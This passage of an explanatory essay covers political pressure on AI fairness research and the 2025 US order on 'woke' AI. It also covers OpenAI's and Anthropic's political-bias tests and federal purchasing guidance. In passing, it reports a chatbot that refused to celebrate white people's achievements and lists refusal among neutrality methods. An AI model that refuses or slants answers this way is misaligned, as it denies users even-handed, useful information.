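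Some of that research may really have changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name and found that 49 rewrote the aims concerning that group. In some cases, active clinical trials suggested that the work was continuing. Xie and colleagues conclude that the edited summaries cannot show whether the research itself changed.

They also found that the vocabulary had spread gradually. The share of new NIH grants with at least one of the suspect terms rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. Not all of the rise came from new people joining, because the same researchers also used the terms more over time. Presidents of both parties held office in those years, so the rise was not simply obedience to one government, whereas the sudden fall in 2025 followed a direct instruction.

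Researchers may also avoid words when nobody has told them to. *Science under Threat?* (2026) found that economists made less use of words on the government's list of suspect words, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The effect remained after adjusting for universities' financial troubles and their own changes to DEI policy, which points to self-censorship. The number of American papers also fell relative to British ones, and fell more for papers about gender, race or the environment, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether economists dropped those subjects.

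Changing a project's wording doesn't always save it. Andrea Rosso of the University of Pittsburgh was studying whether structural racism raises the risk of dementia among African Americans. Knott reports that Rosso offered to remove the phrase "structural racism", but the NIH still cancelled the grant of nearly $10 million in its final year. In software engineering, *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* describes researchers who changed direction so they could keep supporting their students and publishing. Private foundations could not replace the lost money because too many people were applying to them. This is evidence that research questions changed in a field close to machine learning, but the cases are few and don't show how common such changes were.

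No comparable study of fairness papers seems to exist. Researchers could take every team that published on fairness in 2023 and 2024 and record which groups and outcomes its later papers compared, then check whether those comparisons changed more for American teams with federal grants than for European teams or American teams without such grants. Counting how often the word "fairness" appears in abstracts would be much quicker but would repeat the mistake of the keyword searches.

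### FAccT kept growing

The field's main conference has grown since the change of government.

| FAccT meeting | Place | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | Montréal | 985 | 33% |

Submissions to the FAccT conference rose by 12% in 2025 and by 21.3% in 2026, according to the programme chairs' reports (FAccT 2025; FAccT 2026). If federal hostility had quickly driven people out of the subject, submissions should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly. The rise fits better with researchers following their own interests, or money from other sources. European law, for example, still gives companies a reason to test their systems for bias.

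The growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers finished many of these papers with grants they already had. Some papers may also have been quicker to write, since reviewers in 2026 suspected that some authors had used language models without disclosing it. FAccT also accepts work on much more than fairness metrics. Of the 325 papers it accepted in 2026, the largest group, 115, was about evaluations and how people carry them out, while 40 were mainly about "power and practice". Those headings do not show how many papers compared groups by race or sex.

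FAccT's choice of Athens and Montréal also does not show that it was avoiding the new government, because it had already met outside the United States in 2024. The chairs' reports do not list where authors work, so they cannot show whether researchers had moved to Europe or whether American submissions had fallen while others rose.

### Political neutrality as a new criterion

In July 2025 Trump signed an order that applied the word "bias" to a different kind of disparity. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its first example is an image program that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the American founders and Vikings, a fault much like Gemini's. Another is a program that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. At the signing,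 Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", according to Michigan Public (2025).

The second example would count as unequal treatment under almost any definition of fairness, and it supports the administration's claim that efforts to prevent one bias can create another. The order goes further by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. Social scientists dispute how well some of these concepts explain particular gaps, but the gaps themselves are often documented. A chatbot that reports ProPublica's false positive rates for Black and white defendants gives a true answer that some readers will consider ideological. The order requires both truth and neutrality but does not explain how to choose between them when they seem to conflict.

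Critics of the order worry that the government is such a large customer that companies may adjust the models they sell to everyone to win federal contracts, as Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) explains. The administration answers that it is regulating only what the government buys, and the order says officials should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market.

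Two companies soon published ways to measure neutrality. OpenAI described its test in October 2025 in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*:

1. Staff chose 100 topics, drawing on the platforms of the main American parties and on current cultural disputes.
2. For each topic they wrote five questions, which ranged from strongly liberal to neutral to strongly conservative, for a total of about 500.
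3. A second language model read each answer and scored it from 0 to 1 on five faults. These were dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.
4. OpenAI averaged the scores. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, and so better, than its earlier ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is small partly because most questions aren't about politics. If one question in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the answers to political questions.

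Anthropic published a different test in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Its staff wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The requests in each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A language model then graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. By this measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

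This is an audit with political viewpoints in place of protected groups, and as with other fairness audits, a system can do well on it while performing badly. A chatbot that writes two equally bad essays is perfectly even-handed, just as a hiring program that picks people at random has a perfect ratio of selection rates. Anthropic partly addressed this by counting refusals separately. It also acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

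Both tests need a baseline, meaning a standard for what an unbiased answer would contain. Suppose 70% of voters but 30% of economists support a proposed tax, and a chatbot gives each side half of its answer. If the baseline is equal space, the answer is neutral. If the baseline is public opinion, supporters got 20 percentage points too little, and if it is expert opinion, they got 20 points too much. Measuring the answer more carefully would not show which baseline is right. The result also depends on which positions the test labels left or right. A test built from the platforms of American parties may label as left-wing a health policy that conservative parties in Europe accept.

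In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be completely neutral, because people's judgements enter through the training text, the design and the way users ask questions. They use the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. For example, a model can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views, or be open about its slant. Users could also choose among models with different slants. Each method has a drawback. Refusing to answer withholds useful information, and presenting several reasonable views requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

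The order allows one of these methods. It forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it lets companies comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. A chatbot with an open political slant might therefore satisfy the neutrality principle better than one whose makers hid a milder slant.

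To apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave federal agencies until March 2026 to add its two principles to their purchasing rules. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, left out the words "such as DEI" when restating the ban on favouring ideological dogmas, so the guidance as written applies equally to dogmas of the right. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated the principles in its own purchasing instructions in May. The guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

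Vought's guidance requires every seller to provide basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance doesn't specify a passing score, the topics or who should judge the answers. Sellers can make those choices themselves, much as Pymetrics set the criteria for the audit of its hiring program.
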